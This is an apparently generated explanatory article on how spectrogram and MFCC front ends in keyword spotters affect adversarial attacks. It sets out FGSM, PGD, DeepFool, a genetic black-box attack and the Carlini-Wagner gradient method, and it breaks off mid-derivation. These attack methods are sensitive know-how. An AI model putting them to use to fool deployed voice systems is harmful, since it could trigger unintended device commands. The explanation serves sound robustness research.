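# Spectrogram and MFCC feature extraction in speech command classifiers and its effect on adversarial robustness

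## What is a speech command classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

A speech command classifier, also called a keyword spotter, is a machine-learning model that assigns a short recording, usually about one second long, to one of a fixed set of words such as "yes", "left" or "stop". Phones run a similar model all day to detect a trigger phrase like "Hey Siri", and they send audio to a server for full speech recognition only after detecting it.

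Most of these classifiers have two parts. A front end turns the waveform (the recording as a list of samples) into a table of features. The table is usually a spectrogram, which gives the energy of the sound at each time and frequency, or a set of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which condense the spectrogram. A neural network then picks the word from the features alone.

An attacker alters the recording slightly, so that a person still hears "yes" while the classifier outputs "no". The alteration has to pass through the front end before it reaches the network. The front end might weaken the alteration, make it harder to compute, or do neither.

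### The task and its standard dataset

Most research on speech command classification uses Google's public Speech Commands dataset. In *Speech Commands*, Warden (2018) explains how and why he built it. A model that listens continuously on a phone has to be small and use little power, and most of its input is background noise or unrelated speech. Existing speech datasets were poorly suited to this task because they contained mostly whole sentences.

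Warden wanted recordings that sounded like real use. Volunteers opened a web page on a phone or laptop, wherever they were, and read aloud the words it showed. A program then cut the loudest one-second stretch from each 1.5-second recording, which tends to put the word in the middle of the clip. Crowdworkers typed the word they heard, and Warden discarded every clip where the answer did not match the word shown. Version 2 of the dataset holds 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers. Each is sampled at 16 kHz with 16 bits per sample, so a full one-second clip is 16,000 whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767.

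Few attack papers use all 35 words as separate classes. The common setup has twelve classes: ten commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go"), "unknown" for any other word, and "silence". The "silence" clips are actually cut from recordings of background noise, some of them made near running water or machinery. Each class makes up about 8.3% of the clips in Warden's test set. *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* (2026) still uses these twelve classes.

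Accuracy on single clips somewhat overstates how well a model handles continuous audio. Warden's published baseline correctly classified 88.2% of the twelve-class test clips. On a continuous ten-minute stream, where nothing marks the start of a word, the same kind of model correctly identified only 46% of the words. Nearly all the attack research discussed below uses single clips.

### The network and its accuracy

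That baseline is a small convolutional network that many attack papers adopted as their target. Sainath and Parada proposed the design in 2015 for keyword spotting on small devices. Most people run the version in the example code of TensorFlow (2017), Google's machine-learning library, where a comment describes it as "roughly" one of the networks in Sainath and Parada's paper.

The network receives only the feature table, not the waveform. The table typically holds MFCCs, with time along one side and the coefficients along the other. A first layer slides 64 small filters over the table, each covering 20 time frames and 8 features, and sets negative outputs to zero. A pooling step keeps the largest value in every two-by-two patch. A second layer applies 64 filters to the shrunken table, each covering 10 frames and 4 features. A fully connected layer then computes one score per word, and the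 network outputs the word with the highest score.

Newer models do much better. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained more than 300 models on the dataset and tested them on all 35 words. The best model had an error rate of 1.5%. It used features from HuBERT, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech, and its training data included noisy recordings. With ordinary mel spectrograms and clean training data, the best error rate was 2.7%. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) also puts the top systems above 98% accuracy. These figures are for 35 words and Warden's 88.2% is for twelve classes, so the gap is only a rough guide to progress. Still, many published attacks targeted a network much less accurate than today's best.

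### Adversarial examples

The formal definition is short. Vadillo and Santana (2019), in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, state it for waveforms. Let x be a clean recording, f(x) the word that the classifier assigns to it, and v a perturbation, which is a second list of 16,000 numbers. The sum

x′ = x + v

is an adversarial example if the classifier was right about x, if f(x′) ≠ f(x), and if φ(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here φ is some measure of distortion and ε is a limit that the researcher chooses. The bound does most of the work in this definition. Without it, anyone could record a loud "no" over a quiet "yes" and claim a successful attack.

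An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong word, while a targeted attack must make it output one particular word t, so that f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder but usually more useful to an attacker. For example, turning "stop" into "go" is more harmful than turning it into "unknown".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including the front end, and can compute gradients, which measure how much each output score would change if a given sample of the waveform changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and see the answers. Alzantot and colleagues used no gradients in an early attack on this same network. Vadillo and Santana describe the attack as using a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate perturbations and keeps those that work best, and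 changing only the eight lowest bits of the 16-bit samples.

A third difference is scope. An attacker makes an individual perturbation for one recording and doesn't expect it to work on others. A universal perturbation is a single v that causes errors when added to many recordings, such as all recordings of "yes" or recordings of any word. Universal perturbations suit an attacker who cannot know in advance what the victim will say, but they need to be louder than individual ones.

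### Attacking the waveform or attacking the features

For the study of front ends, one more distinction outweighs all of these. Write the classifier as f(x) = g(F(x)), where F is the front end and g is the network. An end-to-end attack looks for a change v to the waveform such that

g(F(x + v)) ≠ g(F(x)).

The attacker optimises v through the front end and the network together, and the result is a playable sound file. Vadillo and Santana do this by computing the gradients of the output with respect to the waveform.

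A feature-level attack skips F. It looks for a change δ to the spectrogram or the MFCCs such that

g(F(x) + δ) ≠ g(F(x)).

This is convenient because the feature table looks like a small image, so any attack from computer vision runs on it unchanged. But there may be no recording whose features equal F(x) + δ. In that case, the attack is evidence about the network g but poses no direct threat to a device with a microphone.

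The two kinds of attack also limit different quantities. A bound on v limits a sound, whose loudness can be measured, but a bound on δ limits a change in the features, and the same change can correspond to a faint sound, a loud one or none. So a classifier that resists small changes to its features may still fail under small changes to its waveform if F magnifies them.

### Three basic algorithms

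The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and moves every sample once, by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation is v = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), where y is the correct word. This single step takes little computation, but it approximates the loss as linear over the whole step, so it misses many perturbations that would have worked.

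Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Whenever the accumulated change exceeds the limit, the algorithm projects it back, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation within the limit.

PGD can be a much stronger attack than FGSM. In an undergraduate thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Speech Commands*, Hwang (2023) ran both methods against a keyword spotter with perturbations of equal loudness. FGSM lowered accuracy by 29.1%, and PGD with 45 steps lowered it by 62%. Resistance to FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

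DeepFool searches for a perturbation just large enough to change the predicted word, without fixing its loudness in advance. At each step, it approximates the boundaries between the currently predicted word t and every other word j as flat surfaces. The distance to each surface is |f_j − f_t| / ‖∇f_j − ∇f_t‖₂, where f_j is the network's score for word j. The algorithm moves the recording towards the nearest surface, overshoots slightly, and repeats until the predicted word changes. In a preliminary experiment, Vadillo and Santana used DeepFool to change the prediction for 99.9% of the recordings they tried.

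### How loud is a perturbation?

All of this depends on the measure φ, and there is no agreed measure for sound. Two options come from mathematics. The l2 norm of v is the square root of the sum of its squared samples, so it tracks total energy. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any sample. The two can give very different results. If full amplitude is 1, a single click of height 0.1 has the same l2 norm as a steady hiss of about 0.0008 on each of the 16,000 samples, but the click's l-infinity norm is more than a hundred times larger.

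Neither norm takes account of how loud the original recording was. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P(x) / P(v)),

where P is the power of a signal, its average squared sample. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Hwang's attacks ran at 45 dB, which gives the perturbation about one part in 30,000 of the power of the recording. Ordinary noise makes a striking comparison. Baranger and Maison mixed vehicle sounds and gunshots into their test clips at 5 dB, where the noise has about a third of the power of the speech, and the best error rate for mel-spectrogram models with clean training rose from 2.7% to 13.2%. The models and tests differ, so the numbers do not line up exactly. But Hwang's perturbation did far more damage with noise that was, relative to the speech, 10,000 times weaker.

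Papers on speech attacks often report something else, the relative peak level. It compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

dB_x(v) = dB(v) − dB(x), with dB(x) = max 20 · log₁₀|x_i|.

The result is normally negative, and here a lower value means a quieter perturbation. By convention, anything below −32 dB is acceptable, which means the perturbation's peak is at most about one fortieth of the speech's peak. This limit is usually justified as roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The comparison goes back to an attack by Carlini and Wagner on a speech-to-text system. The attack's perturbations averaged −31 dB and mostly ranged from −15 to −45 dB. The limit is therefore close to the average for one early attack, and it is not based on a listening experiment with spoken commands.

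Vadillo and Santana object that the measure depends on only two samples. One loud burst in the middle of a word raises the reference level for the whole second, including the parts without speech, where a faint hiss stands out. They suggest using the average absolute sample value instead of the peak, and measuring the word and the background separately. They define the word as the continuous stretch that contains 95% of the clip's energy.

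*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) tests this on universal perturbations. By the conventional measure, the mean level was below −40 dB for every class except "silence", and in those eleven classes about 90% or more of the clips passed the −32 dB limit. By the average-based measure, the perturbations still passed within the word, but most failed in the background. In about half the clips, the level there was above −20 dB, a tenth of the background's amplitude. One sound sample on the companion page, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, scores −40 dB by the first measure and −19 dB by the second.

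Eighteen people then listened to the clips. They named about 94% of the commands correctly, and only 4 of their 13 mistakes were on perturbed clips. But they rated 65.5% of the clean clips as free or probably free of artificial noise, compared with only 33% of the perturbed ones. In a second test, each person heard a clean clip and its perturbed version, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They answered correctly in 97.2% of trials with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones, and 55.6% with loud ones. The result for loud recordings is not reliably better than guessing, but with 36 trials at each level, the true rate could be as high as 72%.

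The listeners judged whole clips, and nobody asked them where in the clip they heard the noise. We can therefore only infer from the measurements that the audible part lies outside the spoken word, but the inference is plausible because listeners heard the perturbations in the quiet recordings and not in the loud ones. The criticism also applies more to some attacks than to others. Vadillo and Santana chose universal perturbations for the experiment because they judged the individual ones they had first made with DeepFool "undoubtedly imperceptible".

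## How does a recording become a spectrogram and then MFCCs?

The front end F builds the feature table in a fixed series of steps. Some steps discard information about the recording, and others only rearrange it.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use one such front end with a small convolutional network on the twelve-class task. It turns the 16,000 samples of a clip into a spectrogram of 25,443 values and then into 3,960 MFCCs. Other front ends use the same steps with different settings. One complete public specification is ETSI's *Speech Processing, Transmission and Quality Aspects (STQ); Distributed speech recognition* (2003), a European telecommunications standard for phones that compute the features and send them, rather than the sound, to a server.

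### Pre-emphasis, frames and windows

Many front ends start with pre-emphasis, a filter that subtracts most of the previous sample from each sample:

p[n] = x[n] − 0.97 · x[n − 1].

Pre-emphasis subtracts a fixed fraction of the previous sample from each sample. ETSI uses a fraction of 0.97, and *Speech Signal Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides by Shimodaira and Bell (2021), gives a range of 0.95 to 0.99. The subtraction nearly cancels slow changes in the waveform but not fast ones. With a fraction of 0.97, the filter multiplies the amplitude by 0.03 at the lowest frequencies and by 1.97 at 8 kHz. This evens out the energy in voiced speech, which is much greater at low frequencies than at high ones. No information is lost, because the original samples can be recovered one by one from the filtered signal and the first sample. The step is optional, and Vadillo and colleagues skip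 it.

A Fourier transform describes a stretch of sound as a mixture of steady tones, but speech changes all the time. The front end therefore cuts the recording into short frames, over which the sound is roughly steady. In the example a frame lasts 20 ms (320 samples), and a new one starts every 10 ms (160 samples). The number of frames is

(16,000 − 320) / 160 + 1 = 99.

Apart from the first and last 160 samples of the clip, every sample lies in two frames.

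The choice of frame length is a compromise between frequency resolution and time resolution. A frame of T seconds can separate two tones only if they are at least about 1/T Hz apart, which is 50 Hz for a 20 ms frame and 400 Hz for a 2.5 ms frame. The shorter frame, however, locates sounds much more precisely in time. Shimodaira and Bell give about 25 ms, with a step of 10 ms, as the usual choice for speech recognition. Some keyword spotters use longer frames. *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device* (2026) uses frames of 1,024 samples, or 64 ms, with a step of 16 ms.

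Cutting out a frame abruptly creates jumps at its edges, and these spread energy across the whole spectrum. To soften the jumps, the front end multiplies the frame by a window that tapers towards both ends. ETSI uses the Hamming window,

w[n] = 0.54 − 0.46 · cos(2πn / (N − 1)),

where N is the number of samples in the frame and n runs from 0 to N − 1. The window equals 1 in the middle and 0.08 at the ends. A sample at the faint edge of one frame lies near the middle of the next, so the windowed frames together still determine the recording.

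### The Fourier transform and the loss of phase

The discrete Fourier transform of frame t is

X_t[k] = Σ w[n] · x[160t + n] · e^(−2πikn/512),

where the sum runs over the 320 samples of the frame. Each X_t[k] is a complex number that describes the tone at k × 31.25 Hz. Its magnitude gives the strength of the tone, and its angle, the phase, gives the point in the cycle at which the tone starts.

Each frame has only 320 samples, but the standard fast algorithm for the transform needs a length that is a power of two, so the front end pads the frame with zeros to 512 points. The zeros add no information. The transform samples the spectrum more finely, but tones less than about 50 Hz apart still blur together. The second half of the 512 outputs mirrors the first, so keeping only 257 of them loses no information.

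The front end then replaces each complex number with its magnitude |X_t[k]| or its power |X_t[k]|², which discards the phase. The result is the spectrogram, with 99 × 257 = 25,443 values. ETSI uses magnitudes, while Shimodaira and Bell use power. The choice matters because the front end later adds up neighbouring values, and summing squared magnitudes gives a different result from squaring their sum.

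A spectrogram discards phase, so a recording x and its sign-flipped copy −x have exactly the same spectrogram. Moving a click by a few milliseconds within one frame mainly changes the phases, though the window also makes the magnitudes change. Shimodaira and Bell call phase unimportant for speech recognition but add that not everyone agrees. *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak, 2021) notes that phase affects how people perceive speech.

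Much of the phase can be recovered from the magnitudes because the frames overlap. The best-known method is the Griffin-Lim algorithm of 1984. It starts with arbitrary phases, turns the table into a sound and computes the Fourier transforms of that sound. It then keeps the new phases, puts the original magnitudes back and repeats. Marafioti and colleagues tested a faster version of it and two other methods on speech and music. The results improved with redundancy, which is the number of frequency channels divided by the step between frames. According to *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019), a redundancy of 4 or more makes the values dependent enough for reconstruction from magnitudes alone. The redundancy in the example is somewhat lower, at 512 / 160 = 3.2. A full spectrogram therefore preserves much of the waveform even though it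 omits the phase, and the heavier losses come later in the chain.

### Why most tables are not spectrograms

Redundancy also means that the values in a spectrogram cannot vary freely. Before the front end drops the phase, each frame of the example holds 512 independent real numbers, so the 99 frames hold 50,688 numbers, all computed from only 16,000 samples. Two overlapping frames both describe the sound in the overlap, and *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) explains that the two descriptions have to agree.

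Marafioti and colleagues call a table consistent if it is the transform of some signal, and inconsistent otherwise. *Consistent ICA* (2020), a paper on separating mixed sound sources, describes the consistent tables as a flat subspace with as many dimensions as the signal has samples. In the example, this subspace has 16,000 dimensions inside a space of 50,688, so a recording's table has no component in the 34,688 dimensions orthogonal to it.

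The same holds for magnitudes, although the set of consistent tables is curved. This set has at most 16,000 dimensions in a 25,443-dimensional space, so a 99-by-257 table of random positive numbers is almost certainly not the spectrogram of any recording.

For example, if the frames use Hamming windows, no sound can produce a table with one loud frame between two completely silent ones. The two silent frames together cover every sample of the middle frame, so it must be silent too.

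Software can still turn an inconsistent table into a sound. The inverse transform blends overlapping frames where they differ, which moves the table into the consistent subspace. The transform of the new sound therefore differs from the original table. As a result, an edit made directly to a spectrogram can partly disappear when the spectrogram is converted to sound and played through a loudspeaker or saved to a file.

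### Mel bands

The 257 frequencies are evenly spaced, but human hearing separates low frequencies better than high ones. The mel scale imitates this. The version in *AiEDA* (2024), a paper on automated chip design whose test case is a keyword spotter, is

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700).

The front end places a row of triangular filters at equal distances on this scale. Each filter starts at the centre of the one below it, peaks at its own centre, and ends at the centre of the one above. For each frame the front end then computes one weighted sum per filter,

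E_t[m] = Σ W_m[k] · |X_t[k]|²,

where W_m[k] is the height of triangle m at frequency k.

Suppose that 40 filters cover the range from 0 to 8 kHz, which is the simplest layout that gives 40 MFCCs. The top of the range is mel(8,000) ≈ 2,840. Forty filters need 42 evenly spaced points for their centres and outer edges, so neighbouring points are 2,840 / 41 ≈ 69.3 mel apart, and each filter spans two gaps, or 138.5 mel. To convert back to hertz, invert the formula:

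f = 700 · (10^(mel/2595) − 1).

The lowest filter then runs from 0 to about 92 Hz and combines two of the 257 frequencies. The highest runs from about 6,994 to 8,000 Hz and combines 32.

The 40 filters reduce each frame from 257 values to 40, and the whole table from 25,443 to 3,960. This step shrinks the table by a larger factor than any other in the example. Each filter keeps only a weighted sum of the energy in its band, so energy can move between frequencies without changing the features, as long as all 40 sums stay the same. For example, a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has harmonics at every multiple of 200 Hz. The highest filter adds five of them together, so they can no longer be told apart, while the lowest filters are narrow enough to keep neighbouring harmonics roughly separate.

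The table now has only a quarter as many values as the recording has samples, so many different recordings share the same features. The sizes alone also no longer imply that most tables match no recording. Some tables still match none, such as those with a loud frame between two silent ones, whether there are 40 bands or 257.

The lost detail seems to matter little for recognising words. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), an overview of the field, found published models with 20 to 128 bands and concluded that accuracy hardly depends on the number unless the resolution is very poor. It also describes experiments with coarse rounding, which suggest that models can identify a word from much less detail than the front end delivers. Models that received each log-mel value in only 8 bits were as accurate as models with full-precision MFCCs, and even 2-bit features reduced accuracy very little.

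### The logarithm

The energies E_t[m] can differ by factors of many thousands between a vowel and the pause after it. The front end compresses them with a logarithm:

Y_t[m] = ln(E_t[m] + η).

The small constant η prevents the logarithm of zero. The table of Y values is the log-mel spectrogram.

Apart from η, this step is reversible, but it changes which differences count as large. An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 becomes as large as an increase from 1 to 10, so a tiny amount of added energy can move the features a long way if the band was quiet. Changing a recording's volume shifts every log-mel value by the same amount. For example, doubling the amplitude multiplies every energy by four, which adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to every log-mel value.

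Systems treat very small energies differently. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) sets η to 10⁻¹⁰, while ETSI cuts off the logarithm at −50. With samples between −1 and 1, both limits lie far below the faintest tone that a 16-bit recording can normally hold. *Adaptive Speech-to-Spike Encoding for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses ln(1 + E), which is nearly the same as E when E is well below 1, so the logarithm no longer magnifies small changes in quiet bands. On the same scale of samples, and if the software does not rescale the transform, this applies to any steady tone weaker than about 1% of full amplitude.

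### The cosine transform and truncation

Many systems stop at the log-mel spectrogram. MFCCs need one more step, a discrete cosine transform across the bands of each frame:

C_t[j] = s_j · Σ Y_t[m] · cos(πj(m − ½) / 40),

where m runs from 1 to 40 and j from 0 to 39. The scale factors are s₀ = √(1/40) and s_j = √(2/40) for all other j. The coefficient C_t[0] measures the overall level of the frame. C_t[1] measures the balance between low and high bands, and higher coefficients measure finer and finer ripples across the spectrum.

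This step is based on how people produce speech, which Shimodaira and Bell describe as a source followed by a filter. The vocal cords produce a buzz with regular harmonics, and the throat and mouth shape it. This shaping determines which speech sound a listener hears, while the buzz mostly determines the pitch. The two are multiplied in the spectrum, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The smooth outline produced by the throat and mouth then ends up mainly in the low coefficients, and the fine ripple of the harmonics mainly in the high ones.

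Engineers therefore often drop the high coefficients. ETSI's standard keeps 13 of 23, and *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) keeps 20 of 40. Phones that follow the ETSI standard then compress the features and send them at 4,800 bits per second, including error protection, compared with 256,000 bits per second for the 16 kHz recording.

Without truncation, the transform loses nothing at all. With the scale factors above it is orthonormal, which means that it rotates the 40-dimensional space of log-mel frames (and possibly reflects it) but never stretches it. It has an exact inverse, and for any two frames

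‖C − C′‖₂ = ‖Y − Y′‖₂.

If a front end computes 40 coefficients from 40 mel bands, its MFCCs contain the same information as the log-mel features and preserve the distances between frames. Information is lost only when the front end drops some of the coefficients. This truncation can shrink the distance between two frames but never increase it, and frames that differ only in fine ripples across the bands become identical.

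The equality holds only for the l2 norm. The l-infinity norm, which measures the largest single change, can shrink or grow. A change of 1 in one log-mel band spreads over all the coefficients and moves none of them by more than 0.23. A change of 1 in all 40 bands changes only C_t[0], by √40 ≈ 6.3.

Software also differs in the scale factors it applies. ETSI's formula has none. If a program used it and kept all 23 coefficients, the transform would still be invertible, but it would multiply changes in overall level by about 4.8 and all other changes by about 3.4. The size of a perturbation in MFCCs is therefore hard to interpret without the exact formula. Some systems also rescale the coefficients afterward, a step that *A Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Processing* (2023) lists as liftering.

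A network can perform differently on two tables that hold the same information. Neighbouring mel bands usually rise and fall together, while neighbouring cepstral coefficients are roughly uncorrelated, as older statistical recognisers needed their inputs to be. Deep networks can use the correlations, and *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* concludes that log-mel features work at least as well as MFCCs for them. In Baranger and Maison's experiments on Speech Commands, models with MFCCs did worse than models with mel spectrograms. But they compared 20 coefficients with 64 bands, so the result doesn't separate the effect of truncation from the effect of how the values are arranged.

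### Normalisation

Keyword spotters usually normalise their features before the network receives them, according to the review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025). One common method, which *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) also lists, is cepstral mean and variance normalisation:

Ĉ_t[j] = (C_t[j] − μ_j) / σ_j.

Here μ_j is the mean of coefficient j and σ_j its standard deviation.

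If the engineer computes the mean and standard deviation once from the training data, normalisation is a fixed shift and rescaling that loses no information. If the front end computes them from each clip's own frames, normalisation removes everything that stays constant throughout the clip. Doubling the volume raises C_t[0] by about 8.8 in every frame and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so subtracting the mean cancels the change completely. A microphone that dulls high frequencies shifts each coefficient by nearly the same amount in every frame, so most of its effect cancels too.

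With only 99 frames, however, the mean also contains much of the word itself, so the method works less well on short recordings than on long ones. A change to one part of the recording also shifts the mean, which alters the features of every frame.

### Other front ends

Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN) replaces the logarithm. It divides the energy in each band by a running average of the recent energy in that band:

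A_t[m] = (1 − s) · A_{t−1}[m] + s · E_t[m],

PCEN_t[m] = (E_t[m] / (η + A_t[m])^α + b)^r − b^r.

The parameter s sets how quickly the average adapts, α sets how strongly the average affects the output, and b and r set how much the result is compressed. In a steady hum, the energy stays close to its average, so the output stays low. At the start of a word, the energy jumps above the average and the output rises sharply. *EdgeSpot* (Buyuksolak, Gok and Okman, 2026) puts PCEN in front of a keyword spotter that learns new words from a few examples, and trains s, α, b and r together with the network.

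They report that PCEN alone improved results on Speech Commands in early tests, after training on a different collection of recordings. Given ten examples of each word, their largest model correctly accepted and identified 82.0% of the clips at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 73.7% for the baseline. The network also differed from the baseline's, so PCEN's share of that gain is unknown.

Some front ends replace the mel filters with gammatone filters, which match measurements of the ear more closely than triangular mel filters do. Others use wavelets, which analyse high frequencies in short stretches of audio and low frequencies in long ones, whereas a spectrogram uses one frame length for all frequencies.

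The filters can also be learned. *Exploring Filterbank Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2020) trained them by gradient descent together with a deep residual network. One version learned all the weights W_m[k] directly, and the other learned the parameters of filters modelled on the ear. The 2021 overview reports that neither was significantly more accurate than ordinary log-mel features. Its explanation, which the rounding experiments also suggest, is that the features contain more information than the task needs, so better filters add little.

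Some networks take the raw waveform as input, so their first layer has to learn something like a filterbank from the training data. In Baranger and Maison's comparison, raw-waveform models were far less accurate than those with mel spectrograms. Self-supervised features, such as those from the pretrained HuBERT, are also computed from the waveform. Baranger and Maison kept their HuBERT networks fixed and trained only the classifier that followed. These features gave the best results on average, and the choice of layer made little difference. However, one convolutional classifier did better with spectrograms than with features from the smaller HuBERT.

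### What recent models use

Most speech command models from 2025 and 2026 still rely on mel bands. *CircleMatch* (2026), a very small keyword spotter, uses 32, while the spiking network in *Adaptive Speech-to-Spike Encoding for Spiking Neural Networks* uses 80.

| Work | Year | Input |
|---|---|---|
| *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* | 2025 | 20 MFCCs from 40 mel bands |
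| Baranger and Maison | 2025 | 64 mel bands, 20 MFCCs, raw waveform or HuBERT features |
| Buyuksolak and colleagues | 2026 | 40 mel bands with PCEN |
| *Adaptive Speech-to-Spike Encoding for Spiking Neural Networks* | 2026 | 80 log-mel bands, converted to spikes |
| *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* | 2026 | log-mel bands, raw waveform or learned filters |
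| *CircleMatch* | 2026 | 32 log-mel bands |
| *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device* | 2026 | mel spectrogram |

One exception is *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks*, which uses event-based audio, a stream of discrete events instead of a table of frames. But among these, only the microcontroller model relies on MFCCs alone. Seven papers are too few to measure a trend, though the 2025 review also finds that designers prefer log-mel features for their correlations across time and frequency.

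Most of the published attacks, by contrast, targeted small networks with MFCCs. If the front end keeps all its coefficients, using MFCCs only rotates the input. If it keeps 13 or 20, it discards part of the spectrum that current models receive, so an attacker could not use that part against the older networks.

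## Can an attacker compute gradients through the feature extraction?

An attacker can compute gradients through ordinary spectrograms and MFCCs, although several papers from around 2018 state the opposite. The FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks all require the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the waveform. Software computes this gradient by backpropagation, which works backward from the output and multiplies by the derivative of each operation, so it fails if any operation lacks a usable derivative.

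Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, believed that an attacker could not efficiently compute gradients through the spectrogram and MFCC steps, because these steps "are not differentiable". An attacker needs these gradients to work out how to change the recording. Training a speech command classifier doesn't require them, because all the trained weights come after the feature extraction.

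### An attack without gradients

Alzantot and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's score for each word. To turn a recording into an adversarial example for a target word, it works as follows:

1. Create a set of candidates by adding random noise to randomly chosen samples of the recording.
2. Submit every candidate to the classifier and note the score of the target word.
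3. Stop if the classifier assigns the best candidate to the target word.
4. Otherwise pick pairs of parents at random, favouring candidates with high scores.
5. Mix each pair into a child, occasionally add a little more noise, and return to step 2 with the children.

In step 4, the search picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(s_i / T), where s_i is the candidate's score and T is a constant. A low T concentrates the search on the few best candidates, and a high T keeps more variety.

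The noise stays within the eight lowest bits, so no sample moves by more than 255, which is 0.8% of full amplitude, or −42 dB. This limit is the same however loud the recording is. If the speech peaks at a tenth of full amplitude, the noise can reach −22 dB relative to it, well above the conventional −32 dB.

The target was the small convolutional network from the TensorFlow example, which had an accuracy of 90%. Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of the ten commands and tried to turn every clip into each of the nine other commands, which makes 4,500 attacks. Within 500 rounds, 87% succeeded, and the median attack took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. When any wrong word would do, every attack succeeded. Vadillo and Santana fooled the same kind of network on 99.9% of recordings with DeepFool, so the lack of gradients was hardly an obstacle to untargeted attacks.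 (The two attacks did not use the same amount of noise, and gradients may still allow a quieter perturbation.)

In the listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful adversarial clips. They chose the original word for 89%, the attacker's target for 0.6% and some other word for 9.4%. The paper reports no results for clean clips, so some of these errors may be ordinary mishearing. In Vadillo and Santana's later test, which mixed clean and perturbed clips, listeners got about 6% of the words wrong. Alzantot and colleagues' listeners almost never heard the target word, but they may still have heard the noise.

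### Rewriting the front end

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient that Alzantot and colleagues had ruled out (*Audio Adversarial Examples*, 2018). They attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system that computes MFCCs and passes them to a recurrent network, which reads the frames in order. They chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings, and the attack made DeepSpeech output the exact phrase every time.

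The attack adjusts the samples by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. Whenever it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit on loudness and continues from there. One adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through DeepSpeech's feature extraction by rewriting it as ordinary TensorFlow operations, each of which already had a derivative. Their published code, which differs somewhat from the version behind the paper, implements the extraction in fewer than 50 lines. It follows the usual steps from pre-emphasis to the cosine transform, with frames of 512 samples, and keeps 26 coefficients. It then rescales them and replaces the first with the logarithm of the frame's total energy. A comment in the code describes the result as identical to DeepSpeech's own features.

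The obstacle was therefore in the software. The program that Alzantot and colleagues attacked reads the bytes of a WAV file and computes the features with ready-made audio operations. Their code, Alzantot's *adversarial audio* (2017), contains a disabled line that would have run an operation called "grads_op". They may have tried to compute gradients first and failed, though the line alone does not prove it. By 2021, TensorFlow had an MFCC function that "supports gradients", according to a copy of its documentation hosted by NetApp (2021).

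A few months before either attack, a 2017 preprint of *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) showed that gradient attacks on waveforms work when there are no MFCCs. The networks it attacked take the raw waveform and recognise a speaker's gender, emotion or identity. Gong and Poellabauer ran FGSM twice on each recording. With a step size of 0.015, on recordings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error rate of a two-class emotion classifier rose from 15% to 42.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

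Alzantot and colleagues had suggested getting around the MFCC problem by perturbing the MFCCs and then rebuilding a recording from them. Gong and Poellabauer also tested this method. Even without any perturbation, rebuilding distorted the sound more than their own attack did when all their classifiers were close to guessing. Ten people listened to five recordings of each kind. They judged all of the adversarial recordings to be natural speech, but only 6% of those rebuilt from MFCCs.

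In the 2021 version of their paper on universal perturbations, Vadillo and Santana still name the "non-differentiability" of the MFCC transform as the main difficulty in attacking audio. Yet in the same paper they assume a classifier that is differentiable from end to end, and their implementation builds on Carlini and Wagner's code.

### The gradient, step by step

An attacker can write out the gradient for the example front end from the previous section. Let L be the loss. Backpropagation through the network gives ∂L/∂C_t[j], the rate at which the loss changes with MFCC number j of frame t. The attacker then has to propagate this gradient back through the feature extraction to the audio samples.

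The cosine transform is linear, so its derivatives are simply its weights:

∂L/∂Y_t[m] = Σ s_j · cos(πj(m − ½) / 40) · ∂L/∂C_t[j],

where the sum runs over the coefficients j that the front end keeps. If it drops the high coefficients, the sum has fewer terms, but nothing else changes.

The logarithm Y = ln(E + η) has the derivative 1 / (E + η):

∂L/∂E_t[m] = (∂L/∂Y_t[m]) / (E_t[m] + η).

The mel filterbank is linear as well. With P_t[k] = |X_t[k]|² for the power at frequency k,

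∂L/∂P_t[k] = Σ W_m[k] · ∂L/∂E_t[m],

summed over the 40 bands, of which at most two overlap at any frequency.

The power spectrum is quadratic in the samples, so its derivative is linear in them. For sample n of frame t,

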